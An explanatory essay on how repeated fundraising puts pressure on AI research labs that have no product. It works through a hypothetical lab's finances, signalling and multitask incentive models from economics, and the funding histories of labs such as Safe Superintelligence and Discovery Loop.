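# Fundraising cycles as a source of pressure on AI research labs without products

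## How an AI lab with no revenue is funded

A pre-product lab is a company that does AI research, sells no product and has no meaningful revenue. It pays for researchers and computing power by selling shares to investors, who hope a breakthrough will make those shares valuable. Journalists often use the looser term "neolab". Palazzolo, in *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI*, uses it for the research-focused labs that investors are rushing to back, and some companies called neolabs do have sales.

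Venture funding for AI labs with no revenue is recent. Ambitious AI research used to happen in universities or inside large companies such as Google, while startups tried to sell the results. "A venture-backed lab—this is a new thing," the investor Pete Sonsini said in a January 2026 press article that Low (2026) reposted. Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to return many times the investment, and until recently they preferred companies that could have customers within a year or two.

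An AI lab without a product has no customers to please, but it has to sell more shares before its money runs out, and anyone with its accounts can work out when that will be. Founders often present the lack of a product as a freedom. Safe Superintelligence, for example, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, describes itself as insulated from short-term commercial pressure.

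### One lab's money, step by step

Fernhill is a hypothetical lab whose founders left a large AI company and hold all 8 million of its shares. They want $200 million to hire a team and rent chips, so they find investors who will buy 2 million new shares at $100 each. This sale is a funding round, in which a company sells new shares at an agreed price. People usually call the first large round the seed round and the next one Series A.

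At $100 a share, the founders' 8 million shares are worth $800 million, which is Fernhill's valuation before the new investment, or pre-money valuation. Adding the $200 million investment gives a post-money valuation of $1 billion. Fernhill has only $200 million in the bank; the $1 billion is the value of all its shares at that price. The new investors own 2 million of the 10 million shares. The founders sold none of their own shares, but their stake fell from 100 percent to 80 percent, a drop called dilution.

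Fernhill now spends $10 million a month, $7 million of it on computing. That proportion is realistic, since Radical Ventures, a firm that invests in such labs, puts compute at well over half of a typical neolab's spending. A company's burn is the cash it spends beyond what it earns, so Fernhill, which earns nothing, burns everything it spends. At $10 million a month, $200 million lasts 20 months, which is Fernhill's runway.

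A lab's runway depends on its spending plans as much as on how much time has passed. After a year Fernhill has $80 million left, enough for eight months at its current rate of spending. Its researchers now want a larger training run that would double spending to $20 million a month, so the money would last only four months once the run starts. If a new round takes four months to arrange, the founders need to be talking to investors already, and they can show them only what the first year produced.

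Suppose they ask for $500 million. The terms depend heavily on what investors make of that first year:

| | New money | Pre-money valuation | Price per share | Founders' stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed round | $200m | $800m | $100 | 80% |
| Second round, investors impressed | $500m | $2bn | $200 | 64% |
| Second round, investors doubtful | $500m | $500m | $50 | 40% |

Both versions of the second round raise the same amount of cash for the same research. In the version where investors have doubts, the founders lose their majority unless their shares carry extra votes, and the seed investors' $200 million stake is worth $100 million. The shares that employees took as part of their pay also lose half their value. Investors might not make an offer at all.

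They might also pay the sum in parts, called tranches. They could promise $500 million but hand over $200 million now and the other $300 million only if Fernhill's next model reaches an agreed test score. The first tranche would cover ten months of spending at the new rate, and a careful finance director would not count on the second. In a real example, Unconventional AI, a startup founded by Naveen Rao, formerly head of AI at the data company Databricks, raised $475 million at a $4.5 billion valuation in December 2025. That was the first installment of a round that might reach $1 billion, according to Temkin (2025), in *Unconventional AI confirms its massive $475M seed round*.

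Investors might pay $200 million for a fifth of a company with nothing to sell partly because, as is usual in venture capital, one success could pay for all the failures. Radical Ventures concedes that most neolabs will fail to reach the frontier. But elite researchers are scarce, and Radical Ventures describes a belief among investors that a lab keeps some value even if it never sells anything, because a larger company may want the team. In some of these deals, however, the staff move to the buyer and the shareholders get little or nothing.

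### The size of the phenomenon

Leonis Capital, a San Francisco venture firm, counted 119 neolabs that had together raised $94.3 billion since 2024. Only 16 of them disclosed any revenue. *当估值变成招聘工具* ("When valuation becomes a recruiting tool"; 新浪科技 [Sina Technology], 2026) carried the Leonis report in Chinese translation. Some of the other 103 labs may have had revenue, since private companies need not disclose it, but Leonis describes most of the 119 as not yet commercial.

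Some of the 119 are not pre-product labs. Mistral, a French developer of language models, disclosed about $400 million in annual recurring revenue, and Skild, a robotics company, disclosed $30 million. Both had a valuation of $14 billion, which suggests that valuations and sales are only loosely connected here. A closer match is a subset of 60 companies whose ideas are expensive to test and slow to turn into sales. They hold 60 percent of the money, roughly $57 billion. This subset still includes makers of humanoid robots and drug discovery companies as well as superintelligence labs with no product.

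Leonis has a financial interest in the subject. It raised a $25 million fund for AI startups in August 2025, with money from researchers and executives at companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Raises New Fund to Back AI Startups* (2025). That fund is too small to lead a billion-dollar round, so Leonis has to buy cheaper stakes. Its report favors that approach by concluding that only 8 percent of neolab money is in labs with the economics of an ordinary venture investment. The report's totals are probably sound, but its sorting of labs into groups is more a matter of judgement.

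Radical Ventures counted more narrowly and found a little over 40 neolabs, with about $40 billion in funding. It is no more neutral than the other firm, since its survey ends by inviting founders to get in touch. Most of the gap between the two totals probably comes from how each firm defines a neolab. On either count, companies at this stage have not raised this much before. Radical estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and the release of ChatGPT.

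A single first round can now bring in more than a fifth of that. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving to found Discovery Loop with three other Google veterans, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). On December 2, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, joined along with three other firms and more than 200 individuals. Discovery Loop had 43 people at the time, so the round came to about $28 million per person.

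Discovery Loop raised a $1.2 billion seed round without disclosing a valuation and has yet to define its commercial plans, according to *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). Before the round closed, 新浪科技 reported that the founders were seeking $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion. At that valuation, the new investors would own 12 percent of the company if the $10 billion included the new money, and a little under 11 percent if it did not. The lab is starting by automating machine learning research and is its own first customer, according to Radical Ventures' *Discovery Loop*, so this work brings in no cash.

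In the same post, Dean wrote that AI agents had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" on the company's models and infrastructure, and that each staff member was at least ten times as productive as the team had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he did not name. The post is also a recruitment notice, and a lab that has just raised $1.2 billion has more immediate reasons to impress engineers than to prepare investors for its next round.

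Discovery Loop is large but not an outlier. Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI each raised $2 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator*, and Thinking Machines raised its money at a $12 billion valuation before it had released anything. The next round can also come very soon. Ricursive Intelligence, which works on AI for chip design, raised a $300 million Series A less than two months after its public launch, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Ricursive Intelligence Raises $300M in Series A Funding* (2026). The post-money valuation was $4 billion, so the round diluted existing owners by only 7.5 percent. A lab offered terms like those may well raise money long before it needs any.

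A high valuation limits dilution, and Leonis argues that it also lets a lab make competitive offers to senior researchers. To hire one away from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, a lab may have to offer shares that compete with a retention package worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. A round at a disappointing price can therefore hurt a lab that has plenty of cash, because its shares are no longer attractive enough to the researchers it wants.

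Early investors also have to consider later rounds, which dilute their stakes. 新浪科技 describes an example from the Leonis report in which a superintelligence lab valued at $32 billion needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. If the lab is eventually worth $100 billion, someone who invests today makes about 2.5 times their money, compared with 3.1 times without further dilution. A tenfold return would need a final value near $400 billion. If a lab instead starts at $1 billion and needs only $300 million more, the same $100 billion final value returns about 87 times the money. An investor in the more expensive lab is therefore betting that the research will succeed and that other investors will keep funding it.

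Some of those other investors are strategic investors, such as chipmakers and cloud companies, which gain from more than a rising share price, typically because the lab becomes their customer. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that these labs train on, is a shareholder in 34 of the 119 labs in the Leonis count, more than any venture firm. Radical Ventures attributes this to the size of the compute bill, which venture money alone can rarely cover.

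The cost of renting chips can fall. In early December 2026, the news aggregator behind AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* summarised a report by The Information that chip rental rates were falling. Amit Jain, who runs the video-generation company Luma AI, called the drop a "welcome correction" for neolabs. Lower rates make a lab's money last longer if its plans stay the same, but planning a bigger training run would soon use up the savings.

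### Three kinds of pressure

"Commercial pressure" on a lab can come from customers, rival labs or investors, and people tend not to distinguish between them. Customers shape a company through what they choose to buy, which a lab without a product avoids almost by definition. Rivals can hire away its researchers or release a system that makes two years of its work look ordinary, but this can happen just as easily to university groups or the research arms of rich companies, whoever funds them.

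A lab's need to persuade investors to fund it again influences its choices. This influence, called refinancing pressure, comes from money the lab has yet to raise. It is separate from the power of existing investors, who may have votes and a board seat. Radical Ventures lists refinancing pressure among the main risks of neolab investing, describing it as the danger that a team cannot fund "the next compute cycle" through rounds with tolerable dilution. Fernhill's doubtful second round is an example of intolerable dilution.

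In a working lab, these pressures overlap. If a rival releases a better model in Fernhill's tenth month, the founders will find it harder to pitch to investors. Research has no common measure, so an investor who is unsure how to judge it may ask for a paying customer as proof. One way to separate the causes is to imagine Fernhill with an endowment that would last twenty years and no reason to sell more shares. If the founders would still rush out a model to beat a competitor, rivalry explains the rush, but if they would wait, the cause was the need to raise the next round. Nobody can run that experiment on a real lab, so most of the evidence is indirect.

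The need to raise the next round may change what a lab works on, how fast it moves or what it reveals. Fernhill's founders might drop a slow study of how their models work for a project that yields a demo by month sixteen. They might start the large training run before the team thinks it is ready, or publish a test score they would rather keep private. These changes need not be for the worse, since an investor might also push a lab to abandon a dead end by refusing to keep funding it.

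Some argue that fundraising subjects even labs without products to commercial pressure, because investors want visible progress before they invest again. Others argue that a lab can avoid this pressure for as long as the research takes if it raises a large enough round and its founders keep voting control. A third view is that the pressure is useful, because when funding comes in stages, researchers have to say what would count as success and investors can stop funding them if they don't achieve it.

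## The view that fundraising brings the pressure back

A critic can argue that even if Fernhill, the hypothetical lab, has no interest in customers, its founders are still under pressure because they will need more money than they have. Potential investors can't judge the research directly, so they rely on signals, which are things they can observe and use to judge hidden progress, such as demos or benchmark scores. Progress in capabilities, meaning what the lab's systems can do, gives better signals than progress in making those systems safe or in understanding how they work. So the founders move people and chips towards work they can show, and they try to have it ready sooner than they otherwise would.

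The complete argument about AI labs is a reconstruction. Most of its parts come from economists writing about listed companies, managers' careers or schoolteachers. A close match on AI ventures is *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement* (2026) by Laux, an accounting professor at the University of Texas at Austin. Laux models founders who inflate interim results to win follow-on funding, and names AI as a sector where investors struggle to evaluate those results. The model does not include safety, so the claim that safety work loses out needs other support.

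### How well the premises hold

A lab that sells nothing will need more money unless its cash outlasts its research, which may take a long time. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimated when six neolabs would first have a frontier model. Its median date was April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence and January 2038 for Discovery Loop. If Discovery Loop spread its $1.2 billion evenly until then, it could spend about $9 million a month, which is less than Fernhill's burn. FutureSearch also expects that at the end of 2028 the best-funded of the six will have about a tenth of what OpenAI raised in its latest round.

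Forecasts that far ahead are uncertain, and success could quickly end a lab's dependence on investors. In a report carried by 新浪科技, Leonis estimates that the first paying customers arrive within months of a breakthrough in foundation models (the large general models behind chatbots), while other kinds of deep technology might need a decade. Until the breakthrough, however, Leonis expects long research cycles funded by repeated private rounds, with only occasional outside signs of progress.

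Investors in biotechnology also pay for years of research before anyone knows whether it works. But a drug passes through preclinical research, three phases of trials and an approval decision, and each step has a defined endpoint that lets investors set a new price. Leonis treats this as the big difference between biotech companies and neolabs. Laux gives less weight to biotech's milestones and groups the two sectors together, because interpreting a trial result takes expertise that most investors lack. For AI, Laux gives the example of a venture's score on "curated benchmarks", which may be weak evidence of whether the business is viable.

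Some investors can judge a lab's work better than others. If many of Discovery Loop's individual backers are AI researchers, they could presumably ask better questions than a pension fund. The economist Jeremy Stein suggested something similar about Japanese companies in the 1980s, that a firm whose bank knows it well has less need to impress outsiders who don't. A lab could therefore reduce the pressure by choosing expert investors, as long as those investors have enough money between them.

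Investors' criteria are less clear. In early 2025 Safe Superintelligence (SSI) was reportedly in talks to raise money at a $30 billion valuation, and Thinking Machines had just announced itself in a vague blog post. Palazzolo, in *How Can Investors Continue Funding AI Developers?*, concluded that investors must be considering more than projections of revenue that did not exist. They give much weight to the team. Kotite and Rosenberg write in *The Rise of NeoLabs* that the point "was not what SSI had demonstrated" but whom it had assembled, what it was pursuing and how much capital would follow. SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch, and less than a year later investors valued it at $32 billion, although it still had no public roadmap. At the small end of the market, David Roos of the venture firm Core Innovation Capital told Future Nexus that his firm puts "team above all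 else".

Cancelling a safety project does not improve a signal such as a founder's years at OpenAI, which is a difficulty for the view that fundraising brings the pressure back. Leonis describes another signal of this kind. When a lab has no results, investors' enthusiasm for one round can itself justify a higher price in the next. Founders can build that enthusiasm by courting investors or hiring famous colleagues, which takes time and equity but need not change the research.

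The founders' reputation probably counts for less with each round, because their earlier careers stay the same while investors expect results from the lab. At the top of the market, investors are paying for capability. *The AI Neolab Wild West*, from the large venture firm NEA, argues that investors who fund general-purpose frontier labs at valuations of hundreds of billions of dollars are assuming that the next model will bring another step change. Almost all the labs at that level already sell products, so this is better evidence of what investors want than of how a pre-product lab behaves.

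Capability is easier to show than safety, mainly because benchmarks give outsiders a number they can compare with a rival's. A good safety result is often that researchers looked for a problem and didn't find one. If Fernhill reports that its model showed no sign of deceiving users, an investor can't easily tell whether the model is trustworthy or the search was shallow. Some safety work also produces numbers, such as a drop in how often a model misleads people on a fixed test, so the difference is one of degree.

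### Why a lab would polish results that investors discount

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that companies will dress up their results even if investors discount them perfectly. This answers one reply to the critic, which is that labs gain nothing by dressing up their results if investors know about it and discount them. Stein adapted a model of managers who work hard to seem talented, which Bengt Holmstrom first published in 1982 and which is best known from Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, later fixed some errors in the mathematics without qualitatively changing the results.

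For a single funding round, the idea they share comes down to this:

s = θ + e + ε

Here s is the signal that investors see, such as a benchmark score. The lab's true progress is θ, e is the effort it spends on looking good, and ε is noise, such as a test that happens to suit its model. Investors know roughly how much polishing to expect, so they subtract that amount. They then move their estimate of θ part of the way towards what is left. How far they move depends on how much of the variation between labs reflects real progress:

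λ = var(θ) / (var(θ) + var(ε))

Suppose the lab gains k for each unit by which it raises investors' estimate. One more unit of polishing raises the estimate by λ, so it brings in kλ. If e units of polishing cost e²/2, each unit costs more than the last, and the lab stops at e = kλ, where the next unit would cost as much as it brings in.

| | var(θ) | var(ε) | k | λ | Polishing, e | Cost, e²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
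| Reliable signal | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Noisy signal | 4 | 12 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Noisy signal, little-known lab | 36 | 12 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Reliable signal, cash running low | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.28 |

In an example with the reliable signal, investors expect Fernhill's progress to be 10 on some scale. Its true progress is 12, and luck doesn't affect the signal. Fernhill polishes by 0.8, so investors see 12.8. They subtract the 0.8 of polishing they expected, which leaves 12, and then raise their estimate four fifths of the way from 10 to 12, to 11.6. They would also have reached 11.6 if everyone had known that Fernhill did no polishing, so the lab gained nothing from the 0.32 it spent on polishing.

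But Fernhill can't save that money by stopping on its own. If it quietly gives up polishing, investors see 12, subtract 0.8 as usual and end up at 10.96, so the lab saves 0.32 but loses 0.64. Holmstrom likens the manager's position to a rat race, and Stein compares his version to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if companies didn't inflate their results and investors didn't expect them to, but once investors stop expecting it, any one company gains by starting again.

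In the top two rows of the table, the more reliable signal attracts more polishing because a lab has little reason to work on a score that investors ignore. The critic's premise about investors therefore needs some care. The problem arises because investors can't separate real progress from polish, not because of random noise. Making a benchmark harder to inflate helps with this, but making it less noisy doesn't. If secret test questions made polishing take four times as much effort, Fernhill would choose a polishing level of 0.2 instead of 0.8.

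In Stein's own version, managers polish this year's earnings by giving up more valuable earnings next year, for example by skipping an investment that outsiders can't see. If shareholders require a 10 percent return, managers should accept any project that earns more than that. But if managers sell a tenth of their shares each year, and investors give the latest earnings a weight of one half when they forecast future ones, Stein's formula implies that managers will turn down projects that return less than about 83 percent. The threshold is so high because investors who see an extra dollar of earnings raise their forecasts for every later year. With a weight of one tenth, it drops to about 34 percent.

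Stein thought start-ups were closer to the case in which investors give current earnings little weight. If a company's future depends on a product it hasn't developed, current earnings reveal little, and managers have less reason to inflate them. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-tech start-ups had a joke: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Stein's point is a real objection to applying the model to pre-product labs. But a lab without revenue has no earnings to inflate, and its investors look instead at technical results, which may predict a good deal more than early earnings do.

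Holmstrom's model also suggests that young organisations can face stronger pressure. When investors know little about a lab, var(θ) is large, so even a noisy result moves their estimate a lot, as in the third row of the table. Holmstrom found that managers work hardest to impress early in their careers, and that the incentive weakens as their record grows. At a young AI lab, uncertainty about its quality strengthens the incentive and noisy evidence weakens it, and either effect could be larger. The pressure is probably weaker at a lab with an untried idea, where a half-finished result predicts little, than at one building the same kind of model as everyone else, where investors know how to interpret the scores. FutureSearch divides its six labs along similar lines, with three racing for the frontier and three making longer research bets.

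The value of k probably changes between rounds. Its equivalent in Stein's model, the weight managers put on today's share price, rises as a company's "financial slack" falls. Financial slack is the cash that lets a company invest without issuing new shares. Two months after its seed round, Fernhill can follow a dull demo with a better one before anybody sets a new price. In month fourteen, investors will judge the demo it has, and a poor impression could mean selling shares at $50 instead of $200 or getting no offer. If k doubles, as in the last row, polishing doubles and its cost quadruples. Stein adds that even managers whose company isn't short of cash have a reason to inflate results now if they know they will have to issue shares later.

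The strongest labs may be able to ignore this pressure. Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, studied companies whose value had fallen. In their model, managers who know that the trouble is temporary cut investment to raise earnings and show that the company is sound, while companies with strong fundamentals don't need to. They applied the model to data from the 2003 mutual fund trading scandal, so the evidence is about listed companies. If something similar holds for AI labs, the pressure would be greatest on respectable labs that investors might mistake for weak ones. A lab like Safe Superintelligence could stay silent because investors already assume that it is good.

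Stein warned that this kind of short-termism is hard to test for, because managers cut the things that accounts record badly. The same applies to labs, since a study of model behavior that Fernhill never started won't appear in its accounts or its publications. Investors' approval of long-term research also doesn't show that labs do enough of it. Stein made that point about share prices, which tended to rise when companies announced more investment. If managers reject all but the very best projects, investors should be pleased to hear that they have accepted one.

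### What measured work crowds out

To argue that labs neglect other kinds of work, as well as polishing one result, the critic can use Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught after giving pupils the answers to a statewide test.

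Their formal result concerns a homeowner who hires a contractor. Some of the contractor's work, such as finishing on time, is measurable. Other parts, such as care over details, aren't, and without any care the job is worthless. The contractor has limited attention, and an hour takes the same effort whichever part of the work it is spent on. On a fixed fee, the contractor will willingly work some hours and divide them however the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, every hour spent on care loses the contractor money, so the contractor spends all the hours on punctuality. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

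The critic's conclusion follows if benchmark scores take the place of punctuality, and safety or understanding takes the place of care. The lab needn't be cynical about safety. Its researchers may enjoy that work and do plenty of it when nothing else competes for their time. But once a better score means a better funding round, each week they spend on work investors can't see takes time away from raising the score. The all-or-nothing shift comes from assuming that hours are perfectly interchangeable. In a real lab, the shift would be smaller, because an interpretability researcher (someone who studies what goes on inside a model) may be a poor substitute for an engineer who runs large training jobs. It would show up first in computing time, which any team can use.

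A homeowner can agree to a fixed fee and keep to it, but investors deciding whether to put another $500 million into Fernhill can't ignore what they have seen of its work. Money that nobody can withhold later would be close to a fixed fee.

Holmstrom and Milgrom have another remedy that a lab could apply itself. They show that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, then give strong incentives only for the first. Fernhill could set up a safety group with its own staff and a guaranteed share of the chips. This would protect the researchers from having to choose, but the founders, who have to raise the money, would still decide the group's size each year.

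All of this applies to AI labs by analogy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes mostly from ordinary business. For instance, electronics firms were more likely to employ sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when each person's sales were hard to measure.

### Dressing up results before a refinancing decision

Stein's managers face a stock market that reprices their company continuously, whereas a lab's investors decide at intervals whether to keep funding it. This arrangement, called staged financing, has benefits, but it also gives an entrepreneur a reason to "window dress" the project, improving its short-term appearance to reduce the chance of being shut down. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) examines this side effect. An earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), makes the stronger claim that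 the entrepreneur always manipulates the signal the investor sees if the investor holds a simple mix of debt and shares.

The proposed remedy is a convertible security, such as a loan that the investor may exchange for shares. Window dressing then becomes risky for the entrepreneur, because results that look good enough to keep the project funded may also lead the investor to convert and take a large part of the company. With well-chosen terms, the entrepreneur does better by reporting honestly. Convertible securities are already common in venture capital, so investors may have partly solved the problem.

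Laux doubts that convertibles are the answer, because they work by taking shares from founders after good results, and founders who expect to lose shares when things go well have less reason to work hard. Laux prefers to pay founders when investors stop the project, so that they have less to fear from reporting a bad result honestly. But this payment comes out of the same money as the investors' return. There is enough for both when a venture needs little outside money, but a venture that needs a lot has to offer founders less, and they manipulate results more.

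In Laux's numerical example of a related case, where investors decide whether to replace a founder, 40 percent of founders turn out to be unsuited to the job. A payment of 2 would remove any temptation to hide this, but the venture needs so much capital that it can afford only 1.39. An unsuited founder then has about a 15 percent chance of passing as a good one, so investors replace about 34 percent of founders when they should replace 40. Investors allow for manipulation when they set their price, but they still can't tell which of the founders they keep are unsuited. For AI labs, this would mean that money and chips go to projects that ought to stop, in addition to the effort wasted on polishing.

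Laux also finds that a larger follow-on investment makes the problem worse, though that is when investors most need an accurate signal. Fernhill, whose second round is much larger than its first, fits that description. The opposite change offers some indirect support. After Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, internet start-ups needed much less money, and venture investors began to shut down more of them. Laux suggests that manipulation fell, which let investors spot the weak ones. The usual explanation is simpler. Cheap experiments made it worthwhile to back riskier companies, more of which failed. The two explanations are compatible, and the shutdowns alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

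AI founders may be less tempted than Laux's model implies. A founder whose lab closes can often join a larger company on excellent terms, which works like a generous exit payment that investors don't have to fund. That should make it easier to admit that an idea has failed. The prospect of such a job helps less if the founder badly wants to run an independent lab, since in Laux's model the temptation comes from the private satisfaction of staying in charge.

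Frequent fundraising does not necessarily produce more manipulation than a single long commitment. *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing*, a 2015 working paper, compared two short-term rounds with long-term financing and found that total manipulation could be higher or lower with the two rounds. A later version, by Yung (2018), adds that behavior in early rounds carries over into later ones. A lab that oversells its first demo may therefore have to keep overselling in later rounds.

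### When safety work impresses investors

The critic assumes that safety work does nothing for a lab's next round. In the signal model, it helps only if investors both value safety and can judge the evidence for it. Suppose that investors pay w for each unit of safety progress they believe in, compared with 1 for capability, and that they give the evidence for it a weight of λₛ. The lab's reward for improving its safety signal by one unit is then k × w × λₛ, which is zero if either w or λₛ is zero. With k = 1, investors who value safety as much as capability but give the evidence a weight of only 0.1 offer a reward of 0.1, compared with 0.8 for capability on a reliable benchmark.

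The assumption fails most clearly when safety work makes the system better at its job. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for cases where effort on one task makes another easier, so rewarding the measured task also increases effort on the unmeasured one. If Fernhill's researchers need to understand why their model stops halfway through long tasks, pressure for a better demo will lead them to gain some of that understanding. It won't lead them to work on dangers that appear only in stronger systems, because that work doesn't improve this year's demo.

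It also fails when the safety work can itself be sold. *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026), from New Market Pitch, a company that sells market reports, puts the median disclosed round for an AI safety company at $30 million in early 2026, up from $9 million in 2025. It says investors pay much more for companies that could become core tools for measuring or monitoring AI. These figures depend on the firm's definition of a safety company, which appears to be broad. New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* includes businesses that test AI systems for corporate buyers and says that frontier labs need benchmarks "to prove model progress", so some of this money supports better ways to show capability.

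Some labs raise money on a promise of safety. Safe Superintelligence launched with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and people who invest on those terms presumably give w a value above zero. But they still have to judge the safety work from outside. A lab can improve its safety signal by making its systems safer or by choosing tests its systems will pass, and the model predicts that the lab will do whichever is cheaper. Investors' interest in safety therefore helps most when tests are hard to pass without doing the safety work, for example when outsiders design the test and keep it secret until the system is finished.

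## The view that large rounds and founder control keep labs free

The critic assumes that a lab must soon ask for more money and that investors will want proof. Some founders think they can avoid both. They raise enough money for several years at once, keep control of the company, choose investors who expect to wait, and count on reputations so strong that few people ask for evidence.

### Safe Superintelligence's plan

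Safe Superintelligence (SSI) made the case in its founding statement in June 2024. It said that its team, investors and business model were "all aligned" on one goal. It promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", and said its business model would insulate safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures. The founders planned to improve capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so that they could "scale in peace".

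The founders expected this protection to come from their business model, which they didn't describe. Hetzner (2024) noted that it was unclear how they would cover their costs and earn a return for their investors. The claim also covers only product cycles and short-term commercial pressures, which come mostly from customers and rivals, and a lab can escape much of that pressure by not selling anything. The founders mention investors only as allies, so their statement doesn't address the worry about having to persuade them again.

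Three months later, SSI raised $1 billion, and its co-founder and then chief executive, Daniel Gross, came closer to an answer. In a Reuters report carried by Business Day (2024), he said SSI wanted investors who "understand, respect and support our mission", particularly its plan to spend "a couple of years" on research and development before bringing a product to market. That is generous by venture capital standards, but investors who accept that timeline have not agreed to wait ten years.

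The money came entirely in cash rather than cloud credits, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024), so SSI could choose where to buy its computing. One of the investors was NFDG, a partnership that Gross ran with Nat Friedman, so Gross was on both sides of the deal as SSI's chief executive. The round valued SSI at $5 billion, according to the Reuters report carried by Calcalist. SSI's terms were an exception at the time because, according to the same report, investors were generally losing interest in companies like this, which might be unprofitable for some time, and several founders had left their startups for large technology companies.

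The next round was even more favorable to SSI. While it was under way, Fortune (2025) reported that Greenoaks Capital Partners planned to invest $500 million in SSI, which had no revenue, at a valuation above $30 billion. SSI raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, according to iFeng's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) ("Is Ilya's new model coming?"). If both valuations included the new money, investors bought 20 percent of SSI in 2024 and 6.25 percent in 2025, for twice as much cash. Founders and staff would then have kept about 75 percent of the company.

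### What Sutskever told Patel

Ilya Sutskever, who took over as chief executive when Gross left, gave the fullest defense of the plan in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, far less than its largest rivals. Sutskever argued that "the difference becomes a lot smaller" when comparing only the resources left for research. Other labs use much of their computing power for inference (running finished models for users). They also need salespeople and engineers, and their researchers spend time on product features.

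Patel objected that OpenAI, by public estimates, was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, which is more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that a rival's research computing is split among many projects, and that proving a new idea doesn't require the largest possible machine. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he co-created, used two graphics chips. The experiments behind the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, used no more than 64.

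This argument works well for testing ideas but less well for building the best system, where Sutskever accepted that more computing helps. He said that SSI had enough computing "to convince ourselves and anyone else" that its approach was right. That implies that the lab would first test its approach fairly cheaply, then need to convince other people before it could begin the expensive work of scaling. A lab on this plan could have freedom early on and still face the critic's problem later. SSI may have reached that point by July 2026, when Nvidia reportedly agreed to invest about $5 billion.

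PitchBook counted $7 billion raised by SSI before the Nvidia deal, according to iFeng's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026) ("Jensen Huang bets big on Ilya"). Either SSI raised another $4 billion in about eight months without announcing it, or PitchBook and Sutskever were counting different things.

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, with no products along the way, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He liked being free of day-to-day competition, which he said draws companies into a "rat race" and forces difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change because the research might take a long time, and because there is value in having the best AI out in the world, where people can see what it does. He had come to care more about releasing AI in steps, since even most people who work on it can't imagine much more powerful systems until they see one.

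Neither reason is explicitly about investors, though the pragmatic one probably involves them. Sutskever expected AI that learns as well as a person does to take 5 to 20 years. Spread over just five years, $3 billion is $600 million a year, a little over a tenth of what OpenAI was reportedly spending on experiments. A lab with no money worries could keep its plan even if the research took a long time.

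A lab that wants to show people AI could release a product without any financial pressure, which makes SSI's behavior hard to interpret. In early August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month, iFeng reported. SSI had published no research in the previous two years. The date fits Gross's "couple of years", so the investors' patience may have been running out. It is equally consistent with the research being ready, or with Sutskever acting on his change of mind.

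Sutskever used "rat race" to mean competition for customers. In Holmstrom's sense, managers are in a rat race when other people's opinion of them sets their next salary, and a lab is in the same position when investors' opinion sets its next share price. SSI could therefore avoid competing for customers and still be under pressure to impress investors.

### How the protections support each other

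Raising years of money at once postpones when investors next judge a lab. With $1 billion instead of $200 million, Fernhill could keep spending $10 million a month for more than eight years. There was also a reason to hurry. The article that Low reposted described a sense among researchers that the chance to raise large sums quickly might not last.

The difficulty is getting a high enough share price. At $100 a share, Fernhill would have to sell 10 million new shares to raise $1 billion, and the founders' 8 million would be only 44 percent of the total. To raise that much and still keep 80 percent, they would need a pre-money valuation of $4 billion, five times the one they got. SSI's reported terms in 2024 were about that good. A famous founder can therefore raise enough to put off the next round without giving up the company, while an unknown founder has to choose between the two.

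Shares with extra votes let founders avoid the choice. If the founders' shares carry ten votes each and the investors' shares carry one, Fernhill's founders would have 89 percent of the votes with 44 percent of the shares. They could pick the board, keep the research going and refuse to sell the company.

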